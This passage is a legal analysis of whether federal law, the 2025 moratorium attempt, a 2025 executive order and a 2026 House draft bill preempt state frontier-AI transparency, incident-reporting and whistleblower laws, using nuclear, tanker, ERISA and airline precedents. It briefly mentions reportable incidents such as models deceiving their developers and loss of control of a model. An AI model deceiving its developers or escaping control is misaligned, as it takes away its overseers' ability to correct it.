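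English relied on a general tort unrelated to nuclear power. The court in *Bordell v. General Electric Co.* applied the same reasoning to a whistleblower statute, section 740 of New York's Labor Law. The section only stops an employer from punishing someone for reporting a violation. The court explained that it sets no safety standards and does not require a plant to change how it operates. Employees of AI developers in New York would depend on general laws like these.

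### Oil tankers

Washington State has twice tried to regulate the tankers that cross Puget Sound. In *Ray v. Atlantic Richfield* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down the state's limits on tanker size and its design rules. After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled more than 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in 1989, the state created an Office of Marine Safety, which wrote new rules on crews, equipment, operations and reporting. Intertanko, a trade association whose members carried an estimated 60% of the oil imported into the United States, sued to block the new rules. Thirteen foreign governments protested the rules in a diplomatic note, and the federal government joined the tanker owners on appeal.

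The reporting rule required operators to tell the state about collisions, groundings, fires, spills, equipment failures and near misses anywhere in the world. It covered incidents from as early as five years before the operator filed its spill prevention plan. Each report had to give the date, place and weather, list the government agencies the operator had informed, analyze any known causes and describe the steps taken to prevent a repeat.

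In *United States v. Locke* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously struck down four of the rules. Three covered crew training, English skills and the number of people on watch. Congress had ordered the Coast Guard to regulate the operation and manning of tankers and the qualifications of their crews, and Justice Kennedy held that this left no room for state rules on those subjects.

The Court held that federal law preempted the reporting rule on a separate ground. Another statute directs the Coast Guard to specify which marine casualties ships must report and how. Kennedy concluded that Congress meant the resulting regulations to be the "sole source" of a ship's reporting duties on the matters Washington's rule covered. He reasoned that a ship visits many jurisdictions, that separate reports to each would be costly, and that a captain could easily break a local rule without knowing it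 existed. The rule also applied to conduct far outside Washington, where the state's authority was weakest.

The Court in *Locke* inferred exclusivity from an instruction to an agency, although no clause in the statute barred states from requiring reports. That makes *Locke* the most dangerous precedent for state AI incident reporting if Congress gives a federal agency a similar task. Washington argued that its rule resembled the federal one, but Kennedy answered that a state rule may be preempted even if it mirrors federal law, quoting Justice Holmes's 1915 remark that once Congress has taken a subject in hand, "coincidence is as ineffective as opposition".

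The state also relied on two savings clauses in the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which preserved its power to impose "additional liability or additional requirements" relating to oil discharges. Kennedy read the clauses as preserving state rules on who pays for a spill, although those words alone could easily cover accident reports. He reasoned that the clauses appear in the part of the act on liability and compensation, and that they limit only the preemptive effect of that act and two other named laws. In *Geier*, decided eleven weeks later, a savings clause also protected much less than a state might have expected.

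*Locke* has limits that would help a state defend an AI law. Kennedy refused to apply the presumption against preemption because Congress has regulated shipping since 1789, and it has no comparable history of regulating AI. Adkins and colleagues add that the Court appeared to retreat from this reasoning in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), where it applied the presumption to drug labeling despite the long federal role in that field. International treaties also strengthened the case for uniform shipping rules in *Locke*.

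The Court did not strike down every state reporting requirement. Under *Ray* and *Locke*, a state may address the particular features of its own waters, such as depth or narrowness, as long as it does not contradict the Coast Guard. Washington also required tankers to give 24 hours' notice before entering its waters and to report any hazardous conditions on board. The justices left that rule for the lower courts. It was more likely to survive because it concerned a particular visit to Washington, whereas the casualty rule covered a ship's history around the world. When a developer offers one model nationwide, a state has few local conditions of this kind to cite.

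### Health insurance claims

Vermont required insurers and plan administrators to submit claims data for a database of what everyone in the state paid for health care. Liberty Mutual paid its employees' medical costs itself and hired Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts to run the plan, which had only about 137 members in Vermont. According to the law firm Mintz's *Supreme Court Rules ERISA Preempts Vermont Claims* (2016), Liberty Mutual told Blue Cross not to comply because it worried that handing over members' data might breach its duties to them. Vermont issued a subpoena, and Liberty Mutual sued.

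The dispute was about the "relate to" clause in ERISA, the employee benefits statute. A district judge ruled for Vermont, but an appeals court reversed, and the Supreme Court sided with Liberty Mutual 6–2 in March 2016, according to SCOTUSblog's *Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual Insurance Company*. ERISA has its own rules on what plans must report, disclose and record. Steptoe's *ERISA Preemption Is Alive and Well* quotes Justice Kennedy, again writing for the majority, who called those duties "central to, and an essential part of" the uniform system Congress created.

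Vermont argued that it wanted the data to study the cost and quality of medical care, whereas federal reports help the Labor Department supervise benefit plans. The majority considered this difference irrelevant because the state was still directly regulating a basic function of the plan. The official summary published by FindLaw adds that the states' traditional power over public health could not save the law either. According to the summary in Justia's *Gobeille v. Liberty Mut. Ins. Co* (2016), even parallel state requirements could create wasteful costs and expose plans to wide-ranging liability, and the Secretary of Labor had the authority to decide whether plans should report such data.

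Justice Ginsburg dissented, joined by Justice Sotomayor. She thought a request for data the plan already held interfered little with how the plan ran. Justice Breyer joined the majority but suggested that the Labor Department could collect the information for the states or let a state collect it on the department's behalf. In 2020 Congress told the department to design a standard format for plans to report to state databases, but it left reporting voluntary.

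*Gobeille* depends on ERISA's unusually broad preemption clause. Under a narrower clause, a state duty that matches the federal one might survive, as in *Medtronic v. Lohr*. But under both *Gobeille* and *Locke*, which rest on different legal grounds, a state can't defend a reporting duty just by showing that it duplicates a federal one. *Gobeille*'s emphasis on what is central to a federal scheme also makes the states' position harder, because reporting is only one of several things ERISA regulates but could be the main thing a federal AI transparency law regulates.

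Congress can avoid this result by providing that a statute does not preempt any state or local law. It did so in 1986, when it required American chemical plants to report toxic releases to state and local emergency bodies, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. State reporting duties are therefore vulnerable to preemption only where Congress wanted a single reporting system or wrote a clause broad enough to imply one.

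### Airline whistleblowers

The airline preemption clause covers state laws "related to a price, route, or service" of an airline. It does not mention safety or employment, so courts have had to decide whether an employee who reports a safety problem and loses her job is suing over the airline's "service".

Anna Botz, a flight attendant for Omni Air, believed a round trip from Alaska to Japan would keep her on duty longer than the 20 hours federal rules allowed. She worked the trip once and asked a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) employee about it, who agreed with her. When Omni assigned it again in July 2000, she refused but offered to fly if the same official confirmed the airline's view that the trip was legal. Omni fired her, and she sued under Minnesota's whistleblower statute, which protects employees who report a suspected violation and those who refuse to take part in one.

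In *Botz v. Omni Air International* (2002), the Eighth Circuit held both claims preempted. Its reasoning on the refusal is persuasive, because a plane can't legally take off without enough flight attendants, so a state law that lets them refuse to fly can lead to cancelled flights. Its reasoning on the report is weaker. Congress had created a federal complaint procedure for airline whistleblowers in 2000, and the court took this as a sign that Congress wanted a single national system, although the new procedure had no preemption clause. Botz also cited a clause under which federal remedies are "in addition to any other remedies provided by law". The court dismissed that clause, following a Supreme Court decision that called it a "relic" of the time before deregulation.

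Michael Branche was AirTran's only aircraft inspector at Tampa's airport. By his account, a plane landed there in June 2001 with an overheating engine, and he recommended a detailed inspection. The maintenance manager and two mechanics instead ran the engine at high power, a test they weren't qualified to perform. The engine overheated again on the flight to Atlanta. Branche told the FAA. Within weeks AirTran accused him of stealing about two hours' pay by falsifying his time card, and fired him.

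In *Branche v. Airtran Airways, Inc.* (2003), the Eleventh Circuit called preemption a "close question" but ruled for Branche, an inspector who had sued over his dismissal. The court reasoned that Congress had deregulated airlines so that they would compete, and that they compete over things passengers bargain for, such as fares, routes and timing. Letting an inspector sue over his dismissal does not interfere with that competition. A report to the FAA normally leads to an investigation, not a grounded flight. The Third and Ninth Circuits later agreed, leaving only the Eighth Circuit in disagreement.

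The full Eighth Circuit ended the split in *Watson v. Air Methods Corporation* (2017), overruling *Botz* on reports made after the event. John Watson, a paramedic on air ambulances, had told his employer that one pilot was filming cell-phone videos in flight and that another had tried to take off with frost and ice on the aircraft. The company suspended and then fired him. The court explained that a ruling for the employee does not order the airline to change its safety practices, and that a duty not to fire someone for complaining resembles the minimum wage and discrimination laws that airlines already obey. Air Methods warned of a patchwork of state safety standards. The court replied that the other three circuits, with more than a third of the country's population, had allowed such suits for years, and that the company had no evidence of any significant effect on service there.

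*Watson* is especially useful evidence because the court, following *Franklin*, did not apply the presumption against preemption. It read a broad "related to" clause on its text and still found the connection too remote. The court did not overturn the part of *Botz* about refusing to work, so an airline employee in the Eighth Circuit who refuses is still in a weaker position than one who reports. The California and Illinois AI laws protect disclosures, so the employees they cover are in the stronger position.

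Airlines still win under the same clause when a claim concerns how they treat passengers. In July 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, which had ruled for Branche, threw out a negligence suit by a man whom JetBlue had put on its internal no-fly list, according to *No-Fly Lists and Federal Preemption* by the law firm Butler.

### Retaliation claims that failed

Martin Ventress, a flight engineer, won the same argument as Branche but still lost his case. He had questioned a captain's medical fitness to fly and sent safety reports to federal agencies. He alleged that Japan Airlines responded by ordering unnecessary psychiatric evaluations and keeping him off work. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit held that the airline clause did not bar his claims under California law. In 2014, in *Ventress v. Japan Airlines*, the same court held that they were barred for a different reason. The airline said it had acted for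 legitimate reasons, and to test that, a jury would have had to decide whether Ventress and the captain were medically fit to fly. The court considered that subject closed to state law because federal rules on pilots' qualifications are so detailed, and it described his claims as "backdoor challenges" to safety decisions.

The decision is hard to reconcile with *English*, where the test was how much a suit would affect the company's safety decisions, not whether a jury would have to discuss them. It also encourages employers to describe dismissals as safety measures. But the court stressed that it was not barring all retaliation claims, and it had earlier allowed state injury suits over airplane stairs because federal rules barely mentioned the stairs. *Watson* did not settle the matter because the employer raised implied preemption too late. An AI developer in California, which is in the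 Ninth Circuit, could try the same argument, but no federal agency currently certifies AI engineers as the FAA certifies pilots.

ERISA produced another exception six months after *English*. Perry McClendon lost his job at Ingersoll-Rand four months before his pension rights were due to vest, and he sued in Texas for wrongful discharge. In *Ingersoll-Rand Company v. McClendon* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him without dissent. ERISA forbids employers to fire people to avoid paying their pensions, and the Court read the statute's remedy as exclusive. McClendon was not a whistleblower, but the case shows that a suit over a firing can fail if it rests entirely on a right that federal law creates and enforces. Although the statute in *English* also gave employees a federal remedy, nothing in it suggested that Congress meant that remedy to be exclusive.

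GE had made a similar argument from labor relations law, where federal rules on union organizing displace many state claims. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the comparison. Congress regulates labor relations from the first organizing drive to the signed contract because it thought state courts and legislatures had failed to produce a coherent policy. It had made no such judgment about nuclear employees.

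### State remedies in federal whistleblower statutes

Congress often specifies in the statute whether state remedies survive. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees who report fraud at public companies, provides that it does not diminish their rights under state law. The federal railroad safety statute has a similar clause. An older clause, from a 1980 law on asbestos in schools, provides that nothing in the relevant chapter shall "affect the rights of any party under any other law" (reproduced in the Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes*, 2026). In 1992 Congress wrote the result of *English* into the nuclear whistleblower statute by preserving employees' state remedies. It also extended the deadline that the plaintiff in *English* had missed from 30 days to 180.

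These clauses make it much harder to argue, as Omni did in *Botz*, that Congress meant a federal complaint procedure to replace state ones. But many of them begin with "nothing in this section", so a preemption clause elsewhere in the same statute may still displace state remedies. Washington lost on a version of this point in *Locke*, where the savings clauses were in one part of the Oil Pollution Act and the preemption came from other laws. To protect state retaliation claims reliably, Congress would have to write "nothing in this act" and repeat the exception in the preemption clause itself.

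## The 2025 moratorium and the executive order: displacing state laws without a federal standard

Federal law already regulated nuclear plants, tankers and airlines when courts decided whether states could add their own rules. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI, but their plan included no federal rules to replace the state ones. After the Senate rejected it, President Trump directed federal agencies to pursue the same goal with their existing powers.

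### The moratorium in the 2025 budget bill

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. No state or local government could have enforced a law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce". Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, describes three exceptions in the House text:

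- laws mainly intended to make AI easier to adopt, for instance by speeding up permits;
- requirements that come from federal law, or from general laws that treat AI like other technology;
- provisions that carry criminal penalties.

The definitions covered much more than chatbots. An "automated decision system" included any process derived from statistical modeling that produces a score to influence a human decision. Haykel, an analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, thought the moratorium might void Texas's general privacy law because it lets people opt out of automated profiling.

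The Senate had to change the mechanism because provisions in a budget reconciliation bill, which can pass the Senate by a simple majority, must affect federal spending or revenue. A plain ban on state laws has no obvious effect on either. In June the Senate Commerce Committee turned the ban into a condition on money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays for high-speed internet connections. The committee also dropped the exception for criminal penalties. According to *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025), the final drafts would have put funding at risk only for states that accepted a share of $500 million in new BEAD money.

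At the end of June, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and to exempt some laws, including those on children's online safety. But the exemption covered only laws that placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

SB 53 was still a bill at the time. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) reports that Senator Wiener proposed adding the bill's main transparency duties the week after the vote. New York's legislature had passed an early version of the RAISE Act in June. Under the House moratorium, neither state could have enforced those duties. The text named "documentation" requirements, a term that fits published frameworks and transparency reports, and its catch-all for any "other requirement"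 would have covered incident reports and audits. The exceptions for general laws and criminal penalties would not have protected these state laws, which single out frontier models and carry civil penalties.

Developers would have had no federal duty to publish or report anything in exchange, and could have kept or dropped their voluntary safety policies. State fraud law and general whistleblower statutes would probably have survived. SB 53's own ban on retaliation would have been harder to defend, though California could have argued, as in *English*, that the ban regulates how a company treats its employees and not how it builds models.

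The House text barred states from enforcing AI laws but not from passing them, so a state could have enacted a law in 2026 and waited until 2035 to enforce it. Under the Senate version, California could have kept enforcing its law by declining the new broadband funding.

### *Murphy v. NCAA* and the right to be free of state rules

The House moratorium was worded as an order to the states, which raises the same constitutional problem as *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018). A 1992 federal statute forbade most states to "authorize" sports gambling. In 2014 New Jersey repealed its prohibitions on sports betting at casinos and racetracks, and the NCAA and professional sports leagues sued, arguing that a partial repeal amounted to authorization. The Supreme Court struck down the federal statute, with Justice Alito writing that it was "as if federal officers were installed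 in state legislative chambers".

The leagues had also defended the statute as ordinary preemption. Alito answered that a valid preemption provision must rest on one of Congress's constitutional powers and be best read as regulating private actors. The ban on state authorization did not regulate private actors, because it gave nobody a federal right to take bets and placed no federal restriction on anyone who did.

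Opponents of the moratorium could make the same objection, since the moratorium would have imposed no duty on any developer. Supporters could reply that it would have given developers a right to build and sell AI free of AI-specific state rules, just as the Airline Deregulation Act gives airlines a right to set fares free of state rules.

The reply is probably right. The gambling statute forced states to keep restricting private people, while the moratorium would have lifted restrictions on them. Congress has also barred state taxes on internet access since 1998 without imposing a tax of its own. But the reply is weakened by Alito's description of the airlines' right as subject to federal constraints, because AI developers would have faced very few. No court has decided whether Congress can exempt a whole technology from state regulation while barely regulating it. A drafter could reduce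 the risk by stating the right directly, for example by providing that a developer may train and offer models subject only to federal law and general state law.

The Senate version mostly avoided *Murphy* because Congress may attach conditions to money that states are free to refuse. The conditions must be clear, relate to the purpose of the spending, and not be coercive. A share of $500 million is a modest inducement, so states would have had more success arguing that AI safety rules have little to do with laying cable than arguing coercion.

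### Why an order cannot preempt, and when an agency can

Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025 with a provision for the annual defense bill. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general opposed it, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025), and Congress left it out. On December 11, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order calls on Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome national standard" and directs agencies to act against the most onerous state laws in the meantime.

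The order did not displace any state law, and Bullock points out that it does not claim to. The Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, treaties and the "Laws of the United States", and a president cannot make a law alone. An executive order instructs federal officials, who have only the powers the Constitution and Congress give them.

The privacy group EPIC contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). As a general rule, that is too broad for agencies. In *Geier*, a Department of Transportation safety standard defeated a lawsuit under state law because Congress had empowered the department to set such standards. But in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court wrote that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress confers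 it, and threw out the Federal Communications Commission's attempt to override state accounting rules for telephone companies. Since *Loper Bright*, judges decide for themselves how much power a statute confers.

An agency's choice not to regulate does not normally preempt state law either. In *Sprietsma*, the Coast Guard had considered requiring propeller guards on boats and decided against it, but the Court held that this did not prevent a lawsuit under state law over a boat without one. A federal preference for light regulation of AI would likewise leave state law in force unless Congress, or an agency with authority from Congress, made that preference a binding rule.

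A leaked draft of the order criticized SB 53 by name and dismissed catastrophic risk as speculative. The final order omits both passages and names only Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Bullock concluded that federal action against SB 53 had gone from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

### The litigation task force

Section 3 of the order told the attorney general to create a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws. A Justice Department memo of January 9, 2026, established it, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. The task force needs no new authority, because the federal government can already sue a state over an unlawful statute, but it does need a legal ground. The order suggests arguing that a state law burdens interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations that preempt it, or is otherwise unlawful. Bullock doubts that the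 preemption argument will achieve much while there are so few federal AI regulations. He adds that any company with a plausible preemption claim could have sued without the government's help.

The department's first case used the third ground. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado on April 9, 2026, and on April 24 the Justice Department moved to join the suit. The department argued that Colorado violated the Equal Protection Clause by making companies prevent unintentional disparities by race and sex while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* said this appears to be the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the department's complaint did not mention effects on interstate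 commerce, and its press statement did not mention the task force.

Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court rules on a preliminary injunction, and the state has since revised the act. Even if the equal protection theory succeeds in that case, it would not work against the frontier AI laws, because they do not require developers to correct disparities between groups.

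The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. The public disputes over SB 53 have been about whether OpenAI obeyed it. A watchdog group made the first allegation of a violation in February 2026, after OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026). California's November lawsuit against OpenAI, announced in the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), also concerns the company's conduct, not the law's validity.

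A private lawsuit may pose a greater threat to SB 53 than the task force does. On December 29, 2025, xAI sued to block a separate California law requiring companies to disclose information about their training data. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025) and argued that it compels speech in violation of the First Amendment. The case is on appeal.

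SB 53 is less vulnerable to the trade secrets argument because it lets developers redact trade secrets. A broad ruling against compelled speech could still undermine its publication requirements. That ruling would rest on the First Amendment rather than preemption, so it would also limit what Congress could require developers to publish.

### The dormant Commerce Clause

The task force could challenge a state law for burdening interstate commerce even if no federal statute covered the subject. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it excessively, a limit known as the dormant Commerce Clause. A judge applying this limit looks at how the state law affects trade, rather than comparing it with a federal law as in a preemption case. Congress can reverse the outcome by authorizing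 the states to regulate.

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made these challenges harder to win. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small enclosures. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost. All nine justices rejected the producers' argument that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its main practical effects are outside the state. The ruling weakens the executive order's objection that states are regulating beyond their borders.

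The producers in *Ross* also relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a law that treats everyone equally can still fail if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In *Pike*, Arizona had required a grower to pack its Arizona cantaloupes in the state, mainly to improve the reputation of Arizona fruit. The producers lost on this argument by five votes to four.

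Bullock takes *Ross* to mean that state laws are generally safe unless they deliberately favor local businesses. But six justices would still let courts weigh a law's burdens against its benefits in some cases. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, argues that bills like RAISE would fail such a test because they are unlikely to make anyone safer. Bullock answers that New York's legislature disagreed and that judges should not replace its judgment with their own. The Court in *Pike* also noted that it was not dealing with a safety law.

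California, New York and Illinois apply the same duties to developers wherever they are based. The major developers were already writing safety frameworks voluntarily, so it would be hard to call the burden of publishing them clearly excessive. The measures California officials recommended in November 2026 would be easier to challenge on this ground than SB 53, because a state order to shut down a model or train it differently would affect customers nationwide.

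### The Commerce Department's list and federal money

Section 4 of the order gave the Commerce Department until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of onerous state AI laws. The list had to include laws that make models alter truthful outputs and laws that may force developers to disclose or report information in violation of the Constitution. The second category gave the department an obvious way to list SB 53. The order cites the department's statutory role in advising on communications policy as authority, but that role does not include any power to invalidate state laws. The list matters because other parts of the order depend on it.

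Under section 5, the first consequence of being listed is losing money from the BEAD program, to which Congress gave $42.45 billion in 2021. By one estimate that Bullock cites, more than $21 billion of that will be left for purposes other than building networks. Trump told the department to deny this remainder to listed states "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

States would have a reasonable case against such a denial. Congress set a formula for dividing the money and did not authorize the department to withhold it over AI policy. Bullock finds it hard to take seriously the order's claim that fragmented AI laws threaten broadband projects. He compares the plan with the Department of Transportation's attempt to condition its grants on cooperation with immigration enforcement. In November 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island ruled that those conditions exceeded that department's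 authority, were arbitrary, and violated constitutional limits on federal spending conditions.

The BEAD statute would make a similar lawsuit harder. It exempts the program from the general law on agency procedure, and in suits brought under the statute, courts may overturn funding decisions only for reasons such as fraud or misconduct. States would have to persuade a judge that their claims fall outside those limits, and Bullock considers the outcome uncertain.

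Trump also told every agency to consider attaching AI conditions to its other discretionary grants. To keep a grant, a state with a conflicting law might have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce that law during the grant period. If California signed such an agreement, SB 53 would remain valid, but the state's attorney general could not enforce it during that period.

Bullock thinks this funding section has the most potential to change what states do, because even a long delay in payment could deter a legislature. But small rural states need broadband money more than California and New York do, so the threat is weakest against two of the three states with frontier AI laws.

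Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on April 24 that the department had missed the deadline for both the list and the BEAD notice. It is unclear whether the department has issued either since.

### The FCC's disclosure standard

Section 6 is the part of the order aimed most directly at laws like SB 53. It requires the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to open a proceeding on whether the agency should set a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI developers that would override conflicting state laws. The chairman's 90-day deadline starts only when the Commerce Department publishes its list. Chairman Brendan Carr has promised to open the proceeding and described the agency as "open-minded on where that goes", according to FedScoop.

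The FCC would first need the authority to regulate AI developers. The Communications Act lets it regulate telecommunications services, and an AI model is not one. In 2025 the agency had already explored a narrower approach under Section 253 of the act, which lets it preempt state rules that prohibit a company from providing telecommunications. It asked for comments on whether state AI laws could have that effect on wireline service (Digital Policy Alert, *Federal Communications Commission opened consultation*). A group of states answered that the idea was "far beyond the FCC's authority" (California Attorney General).

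For SB 53, the states are almost certainly right, because a telephone company can run its network whether or not OpenAI publishes a safety framework. Lawrence Spiwak, a policy analyst who supports preemption, studied the FCC's options and called the effort "a Quixotic exercise in futility" (quoted in Bullock). If the FCC adopted a mandatory standard, developers could cite it against state reporting duties, but a court would first have to accept that Congress had authorized the standard. A voluntary standard would create no duty for a state law to conflict with.

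### The FTC statement and the recommendation to Congress

Section 7 directed the FTC to explain when its power over deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. The agency missed the March deadline and issued a proposed statement on July 1, 2026. It reasoned that consumers expect accurate answers, so a company may deceive them if it secretly steers its model toward other aims, even to comply with state law. The FTC used Colorado's act as its example and argued that federal law impliedly preempts such a law to the extent that the two conflict. The commissioners voted 2–0 to seek public comment. Comments closed on July 31, and the agency does not appear to have adopted a final version since.

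Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that the proposed statement is guidance, not a rule. It therefore cannot itself preempt state laws, though a company could cite its reasoning in court. The digital rights group EFF (2026) objected that the FTC cannot displace state laws that Congress has left alone. State Attorneys General (2026) complained that the statement falsely implies that state and federal AI laws cannot coexist.

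Bullock had identified a more basic problem before the FTC published its theory. A company deceives consumers only if it misleads them, so it could comply with both the state law and the federal ban on deception by changing a model's answers and telling users that it had done so. The theory is also irrelevant to most of SB 53, which requires developers to publish documents and report incidents but does not regulate a model's answers.

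Section 8 directed two White House advisers to recommend a federal framework that would preempt conflicting state laws. They could not propose preempting otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, AI infrastructure or state governments' own use of AI, but those exceptions do not restrict the task force or the funding conditions. The four-page recommendation, published in March 2026, has no legal force unless Congress enacts it. Axios described it as closer to a list of priorities than a concrete plan. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a later House draft that combines narrower preemption with federal duties for developers.

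The White House contacted legislators in some Republican states to seek changes to AI bills it disliked. Even so, six months after the executive order, Levy (2026) found in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that states were increasingly regulating AI. The RAISE Act and SB 315 both became law after Trump signed the order.

### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Those promises overlap with Illinois's audit requirement, so a developer might argue that the state's audit is now unnecessary. Illinois legislators could consider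 that policy argument, but it gives a court no reason to block the requirement. The accord is neither a statute nor a rule issued under one, so it is not a law of the United States under the Supremacy Clause.

The best precedent for the opposite view is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), which also involved a California disclosure law. That law required insurers to reveal information about policies sold in Europe around the time of the Holocaust. The Supreme Court held it preempted by five votes to four because it interfered with presidential agreements meant to settle Holocaust-era insurance claims. But those agreements were with foreign governments, and the ruling rested on the president's authority over foreign affairs. An agreement with American companies about their own safety practices lacks that basis, even if the president describes AI as a race with foreign adversaries.

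State officials could accept federal standards developed under the accord in place of some state duties if those standards eventually met the tests that the three state laws set for substitutes. SB 53's exception for conflicting federal contracts would not help a developer, because a company can keep a voluntary promise to hire an auditor and still publish a framework and report incidents.

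## The Great American AI Act draft: barring state rules on model development

Neither the executive order nor the White House accord could displace state law, because neither is a federal statute. On June 4, 2026, two members of the House released a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would bar state rules on model development for three years. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it would also impose federal duties on developers. The sponsors called it a discussion draft and asked for comments before introducing a bill. One of them, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the moratorium and then spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a new preemption bill. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed because of Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model had unprecedented hacking abilities.

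### The federal duties

Much of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) follows SB 53 closely. Large frontier developers would have to publish a safety framework and comply with it. All frontier developers would have to publish a report with each new model. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models.

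The draft defines an incident more broadly than the states do. Developers would have to report theft of model weights, loss of control of a model, or "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", even if nobody was hurt. Under the draft, a developer would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which California said fell below SB 53's threshold. But the draft drops the states' separate category for models that deceive their developers.

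The audit requirement goes further than Illinois's. Every six months, a large developer would have to retain an independent verification organization licensed by CAISI. Unlike an Illinois auditor, the federal one would also judge whether the developer's framework was good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. But Illinois makes developers publish a summary of each audit, while the draft sends the reports to CAISI and exempts them from the Freedom of Information Act. Bullock also notes that a developer could pay up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an auditor, but the draft does not clearly require it to act on the auditor's recommendations.

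State attorneys general could opt in to receive the incident and audit reports and could sue developers under the federal act. A state's suit would pause if the US attorney general sued over the same violations. The Secretary of Commerce could set rules on the "minimum quality" of published documents, a power no California official has.

The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft has no counterpart to the registration programs in New York and Illinois, or to the anonymous internal channels that California and Illinois require. The draft would require CAISI to create a way for large developers to report risks from their internal use of models, but it does not expressly require developers to submit these reports.

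### Reading the preemption clause

Section 121 would forbid states from adopting or enforcing any law or regulation "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The words "any artificial intelligence model" make this ban much broader than the draft's federal duties, which apply only to companies that have trained a frontier model and have more than $50 million in revenue. The ban covers every model whose parameters come from machine learning, including a spam filter. For models below the frontier, the draft therefore resembles the 2025 moratorium, because it removes state rules on development without replacing them with federal ones.

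"Development" means what a developer does to a model before deploying it. The definition lists setting training objectives, training, fine-tuning, and deciding whether the model is safe enough to deploy, the last of which is the core of a frontier AI framework.

Under the draft, a company that fine-tunes an existing model counts as the developer of the fine-tuned version. This helps settle whether changing a released model is development or deployment, a question that the Clean Air Act's line between new and used cars raised for AI. Retraining a released model would apparently produce a new model, so states could not regulate the retraining. States could regulate changes to the filters around the model, because those changes would not touch its parameters.

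Internal use is harder to classify as development or deployment. In most of the act, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, but Section 121 has its own definition, which mentions no third party and requires only that someone make the model "available for use". If a developer deploys a model by giving it to its own engineers, a state could still regulate what happens next, including with a rule like SB 53's on internal-use summaries. The sponsors may not have intended the difference, but courts usually assume that Congress chose its words deliberately.

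The draft then lists what survives:

- state laws of general applicability, and remedies under state common law;
- laws on activities "upon or after" deployment, including the offering or use of AI products;
- the powers that the act itself gives to state officials.

The second exception may preserve more state law than the sponsors expect. California requires a transparency report when a developer releases a model, and many of the incidents that developers must report would involve models already in use. The state could therefore argue that both reporting duties concern activities upon or after deployment. But each exception begins with "nothing in this section", so it limits only section 121. A developer could still argue that a 72-hour state deadline obstructs the 15-day deadline elsewhere in the act, much as Honda argued in *Geier*.

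The timing favors developers. The bar on state law would start on the day of enactment, but large developers would have a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor, and CAISI would have 180 days to set up its incident reporting channel. Both the bar and these duties would expire three years after enactment, so developers would be protected from state rules for three years but might be required to have frameworks and auditors for only two.

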